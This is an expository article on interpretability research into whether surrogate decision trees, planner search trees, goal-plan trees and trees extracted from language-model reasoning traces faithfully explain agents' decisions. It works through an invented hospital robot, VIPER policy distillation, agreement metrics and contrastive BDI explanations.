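# Faithfulness of tree-shaped explanations of planning agents' decisions

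## What is a tree-shaped explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A tree-shaped explanation is a branching diagram meant to explain an artificial agent's decision. The reader starts at the root, follows the branches that apply, and ends at an action or a forecast of where an action leads. Researchers draw these diagrams for game-playing programs, robots and language models. They extract some trees from the agent's own computation and fit others to its observed behavior, and the two kinds can look the same.

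Early advances in explainable AI mostly concerned classifiers, which take one input and return one label. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) points out that a series of decisions needs more explanation. A method that marks which inputs influenced an action doesn't show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or what the agent expects to happen next. A tree can show both, since a branch can represent a possible future. But it is hard to know whether the futures in the tree influenced the agent's choice.

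### The planning agent

An agent observes its situation, acts, and observes again. The state, *s*, is the situation at one moment, and an action, *a*, is something the agent can do in that state. After each action the agent collects a reward, a number its designers use to score how things are going. The return is the total reward over a run, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state, so π(*s*) is the action the agent takes in *s*.

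A planning agent chooses by predicting and comparing the consequences of possible actions. Many agents instead map the state straight to an action, for example with a neural network, without predicting consequences. Researchers call these agents reactive. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) notes that even a system that has learned a model of its environment may use that model only in training, to give a reactive policy extra simulated practice. A planning agent uses its model when it decides, so there is a deliberation that a tree can describe accurately or inaccurately.

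In an invented example, a delivery robot carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward by one of two corridors. The north corridor takes 60 seconds and the south one 90, plus 10 seconds for every person in the way. The reward is −1 per second. At the junction, a learned model uses a camera image of both corridors to predict how many people the robot will meet in each. At 12:15 on a working day, it predicts eight people to the north and one to the south. The expected returns are −140 for north and −100 for south, so the robot goes south. At 15:00 the north corridor is empty and the returns are −60 and −100, so the robot goes north. The robot also has a clock for time-stamping deliveries, but it doesn't use the clock to choose a corridor.

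### Four kinds of tree

Suppose a hospital engineer who can't see inside the robot records its trips and fits a decision tree to them. The tree has a single test, whether the time is between 11:30 and 13:30. It predicts south if so and north otherwise, and it matches the robot's choice on 98 of 100 new trips. This is a surrogate tree, in which each inner node tests a feature of the state, each branch is an answer to the test, and each leaf is an action. Fitting one requires only pairs of states and actions. Real surrogates are much larger. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees fitted to 100,000 such pairs per agent, with about 1,800 inner nodes at a depth of 15.

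A search tree records the futures a planner examined. The root is the present state, the other nodes are predicted states, and the branches are actions. Each path ends in a leaf value, the planner's estimate of how good that future is. The robot's search tree has only two branches, with values −140 and −100. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a bigger tree, from an agent that plays a two-player strategy game. Before each move, the agent looks two steps ahead. It pairs 20 of its own actions with 10 of the opponent's at the first step, and 5 with 3 at the second, which makes 3,000 leaves. It then picks the action that comes out best, assuming the opponent will reply as well as possible.

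Designers write a goal-plan tree first, and the agent then executes it. The nodes are goals and actions, and each child of a goal has a condition for when it applies. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can get coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, from a colleague's office if she is in, or from a shop if it has money. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and a BDI agent explicitly represents its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. A delivery robot of this kind might have the goal "reach the ward" with two plans under it, one to go north if the camera model predicts fewer than four people there and one to go south otherwise. Behaviour trees, which are common in robotics, are similar. Their leaves check conditions or perform actions, and their inner nodes set the order, such as "try these one after another until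 one succeeds".

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a researcher can turn that text into a search tree, called a trace tree. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. A second language model read each text and listed every move explicitly considered in it, with the anticipated replies nested underneath. A node is therefore an imagined position, and a branch is a move mentioned in the text. If a language model steered the delivery robot and wrote "north looks packed, south is longer but clear", its trace tree would have the same two branches as the planner's search tree. However, the planner used its search tree to make the choice, whereas the trace tree is a second model's interpretation of what the first model wrote.

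### Agreement, faithfulness and plausibility

The engineer's 98 out of 100 is a measure of agreement, the share of tested situations in which the explanation predicts the agent's action. For a tree *T* and test states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

agreement = (1/*n*) × (number of states *s*ᵢ for which *T*(*s*ᵢ) = π(*s*ᵢ)).

Much of the literature calls this number fidelity, as *ReShap* (2026) does for the surrogates it compares. Fidelity is easily confused with faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people.

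In one more trial, at 12:15 with the north corridor full, the engineer sets the robot's clock to 15:00 and changes nothing else. The surrogate tree's prediction changes from south to north, but the robot still goes south. This is an intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts. It shows that the clock doesn't drive the choice.

The two trips that the tree got wrong were early signs of this. On one, a fire drill filled the north corridor at 15:10; on the other, a public holiday left it empty at 12:30. On every other trip, the time of day matched how crowded the corridor was, so the tree could use one in place of the other. Another thousand ordinary weekdays would hardly help to separate the two. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) gives the general argument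 that if a proxy and the real feature always coincide in the data anyone can collect, a model that uses the proxy and a model that uses the real feature make identical predictions on all of it. Telling the models apart requires deliberately creating a case where the proxy and the real feature differ.

Rudin (2018) makes the same complaint in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, using the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Both features correlate with race, so an imitation could match most of a model's predictions with the rule that it predicts arrest because the person is black, even though the model uses age and criminal history instead.

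Even perfect agreement with an agent's decisions does not establish that a tree is faithful. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can match a model on every input in the data and still mislead about which features the model uses. A low score is still evidence against a surrogate, because a tree that predicts a different action from the agent's can hardly be describing how the agent chose. But a high score would establish faithfulness only if systems that make the same decisions must also reason the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind scoring explanations by agreement, and they do not endorse it.

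Plausibility is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. Any nurse who knows about the lunchtime rush would find the clock tree convincing, even though the robot doesn't decide that way. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail classifier that used race and gender, then an explanation that left both out and featured more acceptable factors, such as earlier jail terms. People with expertise in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw that explanation than when they saw the classifier itself. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

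### Recorded steps and causes

Faithfulness has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a tree is faithful if it matches the recorded steps. The robot's planner logs that it considered north and south, predicted eight people and one respectively, and computed −140 and −100. A search tree with those entries is faithful in this sense.

But suppose a technician once added a rule further down the program, "between 12:00 and 13:00 always go south", and forgot about it. At 12:15 the planner still runs and writes its log, but the rule sends the robot south whatever the planner chooses. The tree accurately records the planning, but the planning had no effect on where the robot went, and reading the log more carefully won't reveal this. To find out, someone has to overwrite the planner's prediction of eight people with zero and watch whether the robot turns north.

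This test addresses the stronger kind of faithfulness, in which the tree matches the causes of the action. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful when the role it assigns to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for driving models that write a rationale before they steer. Behavioural faithfulness can be judged from the written trace alone. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the planned path bend right if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the trace. The paper shows that a consistent trace is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness, because a model can write a coherent rationale and compute the steering by a route that bypasses it.

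*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that a language model playing noughts and crosses described a board with two O pieces and one empty square in its reasoning. The real board had one O and six empty squares, yet the model's move was optimal. A trace tree drawn from that reasoning could match the text perfectly, but the model may have chosen the move through a process the text doesn't describe.

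### A faithful tree of a mistaken agent

A tree can be faithful even when the agent is wrong. Suppose someone hangs a life-size photograph of the nursing staff at the end of the empty north corridor. The camera model counts eight people, the planner computes −140 for north, and the robot takes the south corridor and loses 40 seconds. The robot's search tree is wrong about how many people are in the corridor, but it accurately describes how the robot made its decision. If an engineer corrected the eight to a zero, the tree would become unfaithful and the robot's choice would look inexplicable.

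Lam and colleagues (2021) found errors of this sort in their strategy game, where damage to a base is permanent. In one search tree, a base with almost no health left was predicted to have more health a step later. In another, the opponent had two units of a type that it had no building to produce. They attribute these errors to faults in what the agent had learned about the game. That seems right, because the agent computed its choice from these predictions, provided that the search procedure is sound and the tree is displayed accurately.

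Oh and Jin discuss a medical case in which an intervention showed that odd-looking explanations were faithful. Neural networks had learned to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays, and the explanations highlighted, among other things, the small markers that show left and right on the film. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the fault lay in the networks rather than the explanation method. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

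An odd entry in a tree therefore calls for two separate comparisons. Comparing the tree with the world (are there eight people in the corridor?) reveals the agent's errors, and comparing it with the agent (did the planner use the number eight?) reveals errors in the explanation. The engineer's clock tree passes the first comparison, since the north corridor does fill up at lunchtime, but fails the second.

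### What each tree claims

Whether the clock tree counts as a failure at all depends on what the engineer offers it as. As a summary of the robot's habits it is excellent, and Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" for that reason. It becomes false when she presents it as the robot's grounds for choosing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, find the same dependence among explanations that score or select input features. They take three established measures of faithfulness and show that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. On their account the general demand for faithfulness leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, and a test makes sense only once someone has filled that in. For the four kinds of tree, the claims and the tests that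 could refute them look like this:

| Tree | Claim about the agent | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree, offered as a summary | In states like the tested ones, the agent takes the action at the leaf | Compare the tree's predictions with the agent's choices in fresh states |
| Surrogate tree, offered as an account of the process | The agent's choice depends on the features at the nodes | Change one feature, such as the clock, hold the rest still, and see whether the choice changes as the tree predicts |
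| Search tree | The planner examined these futures, gave them these leaf values and chose by comparing them | Check the tree against the planner's log; then overwrite a prediction or a leaf value and see whether the choice follows |
| Goal-plan tree or behaviour tree | The agent runs this program, and took the action because these conditions held | Check the tree against the execution log; then switch a condition and see whether the agent moves to the branch that the tree prescribes |
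| Trace tree | The language model's text considered these moves, and the choice rested on them | Have people extract the tree from the same text and compare; then delete or alter a passage and see whether the choice changes |

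## Does a decision tree that copies an agent's choices explain them?

Researchers can fit a surrogate tree to almost any agent, including one whose workings nobody can read. The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They mainly wanted to prove safety properties of neural networks, not explain their decisions. Proving these properties directly is usually too slow, so they copied each network into a tree and checked the tree. Later researchers used the same method to make agents understandable, which is more demanding because a copy can be safe and successful without showing how the original chose.

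### How VIPER builds a tree

A decision tree fitted to recordings of an agent's choices often fails once it is in control. A small mistake takes it into a situation that the agent always avoided, and the recordings don't show what to do there. VIPER addresses this by putting the tree in control during training and looking up what the agent would have done in each state the tree reaches.

The method uses two quantities. *V*(*s*) is the return the agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it carries on as usual. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return it can expect if it takes action *a* first and then carries on as usual. Training goes in rounds:

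1. Run the current tree and note every state it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the agent itself runs.
2. Query the agent for its action in each of those states.
3. Add these pairs of states and actions to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from all the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), where the minimum is over the possible actions.
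5. Fit a new tree to that training set.
6. After the last round, keep whichever tree did best in validation.

For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten games each. Step 5 fits the tree with CART, a standard algorithm from the 1980s. CART tries every feature and threshold and keeps the test that best separates the actions in the data, then repeats the search inside each branch. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 − Σ *p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the share of the group with action *k*. It is 0 when every state in the group has the same action and 0.5 when two actions each make up half of the group.

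The weight in step 4 is how much reward the worst action in that state would lose. Suppose a cart must balance a pole for 200 steps and earns one point per step. If 150 steps remain and the pole is tilting, the right push earns all 150 remaining points and the wrong one earns only five, so the weight is 145. If the pole is upright and still, either push leaves time to recover, so the weight is close to zero. The tree therefore uses most of its tests on tilting poles, which lets it be much smaller. VIPER's tree for Pong gets a perfect score with 769 nodes, while DAGGER, an older method that treats all mistakes alike, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

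When a network outputs only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of *Q*. The weight then reflects how much more probable the network makes one action than another.

### What the theorem guarantees

Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after enough rounds,

return of the copy ≥ return of the agent − *T*ε − *c*.

Here *T* is the length of a run, ε is the average training error with each mismatch weighted by its cost, and *c* is a term that hardly grows with *T*. The proof covers a parent method called Q-DAGGER, which needs a convex training error, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum. VIPER is a practical adaptation of Q-DAGGER, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the decision trees it produces because their training error isn't convex.

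Even where the theorem applies, it concerns return, so a copy can satisfy it while choosing different actions from the agent's, as long as the differences reduce the return only slightly. Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example in which an agent starts in the middle of a long row of cells. A prize of *T* points lies just below the second cell from the left, and a prize worth slightly less than *T* lies at the right-hand end. The agent walks left and turns down at the cell above the prize. A copy that always goes left matches the agent at every step except the turn, so it misses the prize and scores nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees with the agent at nearly every step but collects almost *T* points (more than 299 if *T* is 300).

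Two policies can also earn the same return but behave differently. For a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that scored perfectly over 50 games, as did the network it copied. An automated proof tool then found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree moves the paddle back and forth and may miss. The network didn't fail in that case. Anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed this fault to the network, and might have missed the network's own faults, which nobody could check for.

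A student project by Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, has a milder example. Their tree balanced a pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 runs, matching the network's perfect record. The network pushed the cart smoothly, but the tree jerked it rapidly from side to side. Their figures for how far the pole swung contradict each other, but the jerking is still easy to believe because a tree of this kind can output only a few fixed forces.

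### Agreement on whose states?

Agreement depends on which states go into the average. If *d*(*s*) is the share of the test states that are *s*, then

agreement = Σₛ *d*(*s*) × [*T*(*s*) = π(*s*)],

where *T*(*s*) is now the tree's action, π(*s*) is the agent's, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A simple share of matches leaves open who visited the states.

A tree might match the agent in every familiar state and in no unfamiliar one. If the agent spends 2% of its time in unfamiliar states, agreement measured on the agent's states is 98%. If the tree is in control, an early mistake may lead to unfamiliar states for half of the run, and agreement measured on the tree's states is then 50%. The agent's states are the natural choice for explaining the agent, and the tree's for predicting how the tree would do in its place. Neither is ideal for investigating an accident,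 because accidents tend to happen in rare states, which barely affect the average.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* studies drones that coordinate by sending each other messages. Its decision trees agreed with the networks they copied on 97.9% of 20,000 held-out examples. Of the mismatches, 68% occurred where three or more other drones were within communication range, and only 7% where another drone was close enough to threaten a collision. This is reassuring about collisions, but less so about using the trees to explain how the drones coordinate in a crowd. According to the paper, its safety results hold for drones that start at random positions and might not hold for drones that start bunched together.

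Small error rates add up over a run. If a tree agrees with the agent on 95% of steps and its errors are independent, it has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of matching the agent throughout a 50-step run. Real errors are rarely independent, however. An average of 2.5 mismatches per run could mean that every run has two or three, so the tree never matches a whole run, or that all the mismatches fall in one run out of twenty, so the tree matches the other 95% of runs completely.

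The study proves that the true probability of a bad event can exceed the tree's by at most the number of steps times the error rate. For the drones, with 200 steps and an error rate of 0.021, that limit is 4.2, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. The study therefore also ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes. They collided in 0.2% of runs, compared with the tree model's prediction of 0.3%, and captured all three targets in time in 48.2%, compared with a predicted 43.8%. The larger gap may well come from those crowded states.

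### What recent studies found

Agreement with the agent and return did not always rise together in Qian and Zhao (2026), *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. They trained agents with three standard algorithms on two Atari games, Ms Pac-Man and Road Runner, and used a network to compress each screen into 16 numbers. For each state they computed Shapley values, which divide the credit for the agent's choice among the 16 numbers according to how much each one adds, on average, to every combination of the others. They used these values to sort the states into one group per action. For each pair of groups, they found the state nearest the border and recorded the agent's action there. Ms Pac-Man has 9 actions, which makes 36 pairs, and Road Runner has 18, which makes 153. They then fitted decision trees and two types of regression to these few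 points.

One of Qian and Zhao's logistic regressions, a weighted formula rather than a tree, agreed with its Ms Pac-Man agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. A decision tree scored slightly higher than its Road Runner agent but agreed with it in only 54.7% of states, so it may be a good player but is a poor description of the agent. The trees are also hard to interpret because, as Qian and Zhao acknowledge, the features have no clear meaning. One tree begins by testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and a reader could follow every branch correctly without knowing whether it concerned a ghost or a pellet.

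In the drone study, by contrast, trees reached high agreement with the network using features that people can understand. A tree fitted to the 14 numbers that each drone observes agreed with the network only 78.2% of the time. Adding features that the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received from neighbours, raised agreement to 97.9%. Agreement also depended on the tree's depth, rising from 91.2% at depth 10 to 97.9% at depth 15. Going to depth 20 added another 0.4 points but more than doubled the number of tests, to about 4,200.

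Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, measured return instead. They copied ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves and then tried to prune them. On most tasks, the unpruned tree's return was about the same as its network's. The tree did much worse on two simulated running robots, scoring 5,023 to the network's 8,898 on HalfCheetah and 1,815 to 3,917 on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic suspect the limit on leaves was the cause. On one version of a moon-landing task, the tree beat its network by 233 to 149. They suggest that the simpler tree generalised better, which would mean it gained its advantage by acting differently from the network.

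Their most successful pruning method counts how often each node is visited in play, removes the least visited nodes in batches, and runs the tree again. It keeps a cut if the return stays above a floor, and otherwise splits the batch in half and tries again. On another version of the moon landing, pruning reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves to 116 and then to 32, while the return went from 236.5 to 137.9 and then to 206.4. Returns vary so much between runs that it is unclear which of the two smaller trees performs better. For explanation, the bigger concern is that the method checks each cut only for its effect on return, not for whether the tree still agrees with the agent, so pruning can make a tree more readable but less like the agent.

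### Why a matching tree can give the wrong reasons

A tree that agrees with the agent almost everywhere can still test the wrong features, as the hospital robot's clock tree did. CART compares features only by how well they separate the recorded actions, without using any information about what the agent computed. If a clock separates the actions slightly better than a noisy count of people, CART puts the clock at the top of the tree.

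The Pong network, for instance, takes screen images as its input, while VIPER's tree for it tests a few numbers such as the ball's position and speed. Those numbers may correspond to something inside the network, but copying its choices doesn't show that they do. In the drone example, each drone's network combines its neighbours' messages before choosing an action, using learned attention weights that set how much each message counts. Features based on those weights account for fewer than 3% of the tests in the trees. The 97.9% agreement doesn't show whether the weights hardly matter to the choice or the trees use other features in their place. The second explanation is quite possible, since the researchers could recover the weights in coarse form from distances and messages with 96.2% accuracy.

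Quite different copies can also match an agent about equally well. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, allow a copy to start with a weighted sum of features and to use ordinary trees after that. For one agent that balanced a pole, the best ordinary tree had a depth of 6 and an agreement of 97%. Their method found a copy with an agreement of over 99% that consists of a single rule:

push right if 2.18 × cart position + 7.22 × cart speed + 20.64 × pole angle + 25.33 × pole speed > −1, and otherwise push left.

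The tree and the formula both earned the maximum return. The tree implies that the agent checks quantities one at a time against thresholds, while the formula implies that it weighs all four together. The formula matches the agent's choices slightly more often, which makes it a better copy but doesn't show how the agent decides. The agent was a neural network and may have used neither method.

In another example, two kinds of decision tree both match the best policy in every cell of a small grid. The policy is to leave by the left exit from any cell below the diagonal and by the right exit from any cell above it. An ordinary tree tests one coordinate at a time, so it has to build the diagonal as a staircase, which takes 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid and 21 for a 10 × 10 grid. A tree that tests a weighted sum of the two coordinates needs only one test for any size of grid. Someone reading the staircase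 might well think, wrongly, that the third column is special.

The path through a tree can also include tests that aren't needed to determine the decision. Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, define an explanation as a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever else is true. It is minimal if dropping any of the facts breaks the guarantee. In their example, a traveller called Yvette has to use a toll road. She drives to the toll gate if she has a pass or cash, and to a cash machine first if she has neither.

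A tree for Yvette might first test whether she has a pass, and send her to the gate if she does. If she doesn't, it tests for cash, and sends her to the gate with cash or to the cash machine without it. When she has cash but no pass, the path is "no pass, has cash, drive to the gate". The missing pass is irrelevant, because she would drive to the gate with a pass too. Looking for useless nodes wouldn't reveal this problem, because the tree as a whole needs both tests. If she has both a pass and cash, the tree stops at the pass. A second tree that tests for cash first would make the same choice in every possible state, but would give cash as the reason. The order of the tests therefore determines which reason a reader sees, although Selvey and colleagues accept either fact as an explanation here.

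Some redundancy is easy to remove. Ringer and Tokic merge any two branches that end in the same action, without changing the tree's predictions. This wouldn't remove Yvette's irrelevant test, because the two branches below it differ. Selvey and colleagues don't use a surrogate. They translate the agent's network into constraints and use a solver to search for a state that keeps the listed facts but changes the decision. If there is none, they drop a fact and search again. This gives a guarantee about the agent itself in every state, which no sample of states can provide. The guarantee covers only inputs and choices, not how the network gets from one to the other.

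With a planning agent, the tree also leaves out the look-ahead. One of the agents that Bastani and colleagues copied was a controller that uses a model of the cart and pole to plan its pushes over the next 50 steps. VIPER turned it into a tree with three nodes, consisting of one test on the current state and a formula for the push on each branch. The tree achieved a perfect return. It shows how hard the controller pushes in any situation, but not what the controller predicted would happen if it pushed differently.

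Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, object that many reasonable questions about an agent's performance can't be answered with trees fitted to actions alone. Their method chooses each test to separate three things at once: the agent's actions, the returns that follow and the way the state is changing. In a simple driving task, they found signs of regions where the expected return varied a lot while the action stayed the same. Fitting a tree only to actions gives no reason to divide such a region, so a car that is about to crash could end up in the same leaf as a safe one if both are braking. Adding returns and changes of state gives the reader a forecast, which is enough for many purposes. But the forecast is an average of what followed in the recorded data, while a planning agent makes its own predictions, which may be different and may be wrong. Bewley and Lawry accept that studying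 an agent purely from the outside is limited.

### Running the tree instead of the agent

Most of these objections no longer apply if the tree replaces the agent. Following a path from root to leaf then produces the action, so the tree is faithful by construction. Rudin similarly recommends using an interpretable model from the start for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box completely would make the black box unnecessary, while one that doesn't match it completely is wrong somewhere.

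I think the argument is right about faithfulness, but a deployed tree explains its own choices, not those of the network it came from. Faithfulness also doesn't make the tree's reasons good. If the hospital ran its robot on the clock tree, the robot's choices really would depend on the clock, and the robot would drive into the crowd at the next fire drill.

Replacing the agent with a tree can also lower the return, and avoiding that loss can require a very large tree. The last column below gives the original agent's return, except in the final two rows, where it gives the best possible return.

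| Study | Task | Size of tree | Return of tree | Return to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Bastani and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Ringer and Tokic | HalfCheetah | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Balancing a pole | up to 1,024 leaves | 488 | 500 |
| Vos and Verwer | 3D navigation | 7 tests | 1.00 | 1.00 |
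| Vos and Verwer | Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 7 tests | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The two HalfCheetah results come from different networks, so they don't isolate the effect of tree size. They do suggest that a tree can keep most of the return on a hard task if it is allowed to grow far too large for anyone to read in full. A person can still follow a single decision in a big tree. In the drone study, each decision takes at most 15 tests.

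The last two rows come from Vos and Verwer (2023), who asked in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* how good a small tree can be if it doesn't have to copy an agent. Their method needs a complete description of the task, including the probability of every outcome of every action. It searches for the tree of a given size with the highest return, and can prove that no better tree of that size exists. They tested it on 13 small tasks with trees of depth 3, which have at most 7 tests and 8 leaves. The tree came close to the best possible return in 8 of them.

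VIPER did worse than this on most of the tasks, even though Vos and Verwer gave it perfect agents to copy. Copying a complicated agent is a poor way to get a good small tree. In the frozen lake task, for example, an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and Vos and Verwer's scored 0.68. The perfect agent often passes through the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy what the agent does there. But the tree was too simple to get that far, and it had too few leaves for the left-hand side, where it fell into holes.

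Exact copying also makes a tree larger than it needs to be to achieve the same return. In the 3D navigation task, a tree that reproduced the perfect agent's choice in every state needed 68 tests, while the best tree of depth 3 achieved the same return with 7. Most of what the larger tree describes doesn't affect the return, although someone who wanted to know what the original agent does would need those details.

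Direct optimisation needs a complete description of the task, which is rarely available outside small problems, and the search gets slow. On noughts and crosses against a random opponent, a task with 2,424 states, the direct method had reached only 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER's tree scored 0.80.

### Most of these agents don't plan

Nearly all the agents in these studies, including the Atari players, the drones and the running robots, were reactive neural networks. The clearest exception is the controller that looks 50 steps ahead. Vos and Verwer's perfect agents and the drivers in Bewley and Lawry's study are borderline cases. Their policies come from dynamic programming, which works out the best action for every state in advance, so the agent only looks up each action when it needs to act.

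A decision tree's tests on the present state are at least the right type of description for a reactive network, even if the tree uses the wrong tests. A planner chooses by comparing possible futures, and no set of tests on the present state describes that comparison. A surrogate tree can still summarise what a planner tends to do, but it is an incomplete account of how the planner chose, even if it predicts every action correctly.

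The agreement figures may not carry over to planners either. A planner's choice can depend on a single reply several moves ahead, and two positions that look almost the same can require opposite moves. Copying those choices accurately might take an enormous tree, but the 97.9% agreement for drones that don't plan is weak evidence either way. Some planners also sample possible futures at random, so they can choose differently on two visits to the same state. Agreement then needs a new definition, because π(*s*) is no longer a single action.

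Planners also respond to changes that a surrogate can't detect. If someone changes a planner's goal or corrects its model of the world, its choices can change at once, even if every feature of the present state stays the same. The surrogate keeps predicting the old choices until someone refits it to new data.

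## Is an explanation faithful when the agent itself runs on a tree of goals?

Some agents don't need a surrogate because their designers wrote the program as a tree. If someone edits a goal, the tree changes with it, so an explanation taken from the tree doesn't go out of date the way a fitted copy does. Such an explanation is largely faithful by construction to how the program branches. This is less true of the sentences people read, which leave things out and can include reasons the program never computed.

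### How a goal-plan tree runs

In the goal-plan trees of *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can act, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. Each goal has children, and its type determines what the agent does with them:

- *all*: do every child, in any order.
- *seq*: do every child, from first to last.
- *one*: choose one child whose condition holds, and do it.
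- *sone*: go through the children in a fixed order and do the first one whose condition holds.
- *xone*: do the one child whose condition holds. The designer has declared that no two of the conditions can hold together.

The hospital robot's goal "reach the ward" could be an *xone* node, because the camera model predicts either fewer than four people to the north or at least four. If an action fails, each *seq* or *all* goal above it fails too, until the failure reaches a goal with another option to try.

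### The coffee example

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues follow Jo, an academic who needs coffee while visiting another university. The top goal, "get coffee", is a *one* node with the three options described earlier: the kitchen (with a staff card), the office of Ann, a colleague (if she is in), and the shop (with money). Each option is a *seq* node. The kitchen steps are to get a card, go to the kitchen and use the machine. Getting a card is another *one* node, because the agent can use its own card or a colleague's.

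Suppose an agent with this tree fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, the full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

| Part of the answer | Where it comes from | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: get kitchen coffee | The *seq* goal above the action | Fetching a card was the first step towards it |
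| Belief: I have my own card | The condition on fetching it | Made the action possible |
| Belief: a staff card is available | The condition on the kitchen option | Made the kitchen possible |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | The failed condition on the office option | Ruled out the office |
| Preference: my own card over a colleague's | The choice between two available cards | Settled which card to use |
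| Preference: the kitchen over the shop | The choice between two available options | Settled where to go |

The answer leaves out the general desire for coffee, since "get kitchen coffee" already implies it.

The two preferences have weaker support than the other parts of the explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* infers them from the agent's choice, counting any option that was available but not taken as less preferred than the one taken. The explanation would therefore contain the same two lines even if the agent had no preference and chose at random.

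The inferred preference can even be the opposite of the real one. In the original example, the designers label each option with its quality, cost and distance, and Jo cares most about quality. The kitchen machine makes only a "coffee-like substance". If an agent with Jo's preferences and enough money ended up in the kitchen because of a bug, the explanation would still include the false statement that it preferred the kitchen to the shop. Adding the quality labels to the tree, which the 2026 paper allows, would help as long as the agent uses them to choose.

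Ann's absence raises a different problem. The answer includes it because it ruled out the office, whether or not the agent would otherwise have gone there. If the agent preferred the kitchen anyway, her absence made no difference, as with Yvette's missing pass at the toll road. An engineer could check whether her absence mattered by setting the belief to "Ann is in" and running the choice again.

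Preferences are the part of these explanations that people value most, even though the 2026 rules support them least. Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of Jo's behaviour. The two ranked highest were one that combined preferences with beliefs and one that compared the chosen coffee with the alternatives. In a second survey, about a software assistant, including preferences was the factor most strongly associated with a high rank.

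### Why this and not that?

People who ask "why did you do that?" often have a particular alternative in mind, the foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* uses the foil to select part of the full answer:

1. Find the lowest goal in the tree that lies above both the action and the foil. This is where the agent chose between them.
2. Drop the desires and conditions that belong to goals above both, because they don't favour either.
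3. Drop the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that a person who asks about this action wasn't surprised by the earlier ones.
4. Keep the preferences and the ruled-out options at the point of choice and on the branch below it that leads to the action. At a *sone* node, also drop any option that comes before the foil's in the order.

If someone asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, the lowest shared goal is "get a staff card". Only two of the six parts remain, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use that card. If the foil is going to the shop, the lowest shared goal is "get coffee", at the top of the tree. All six parts then remain under the same rules, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with choosing the kitchen over the shop. The answer gets shorter only if the foil is fairly close to the action in the tree.

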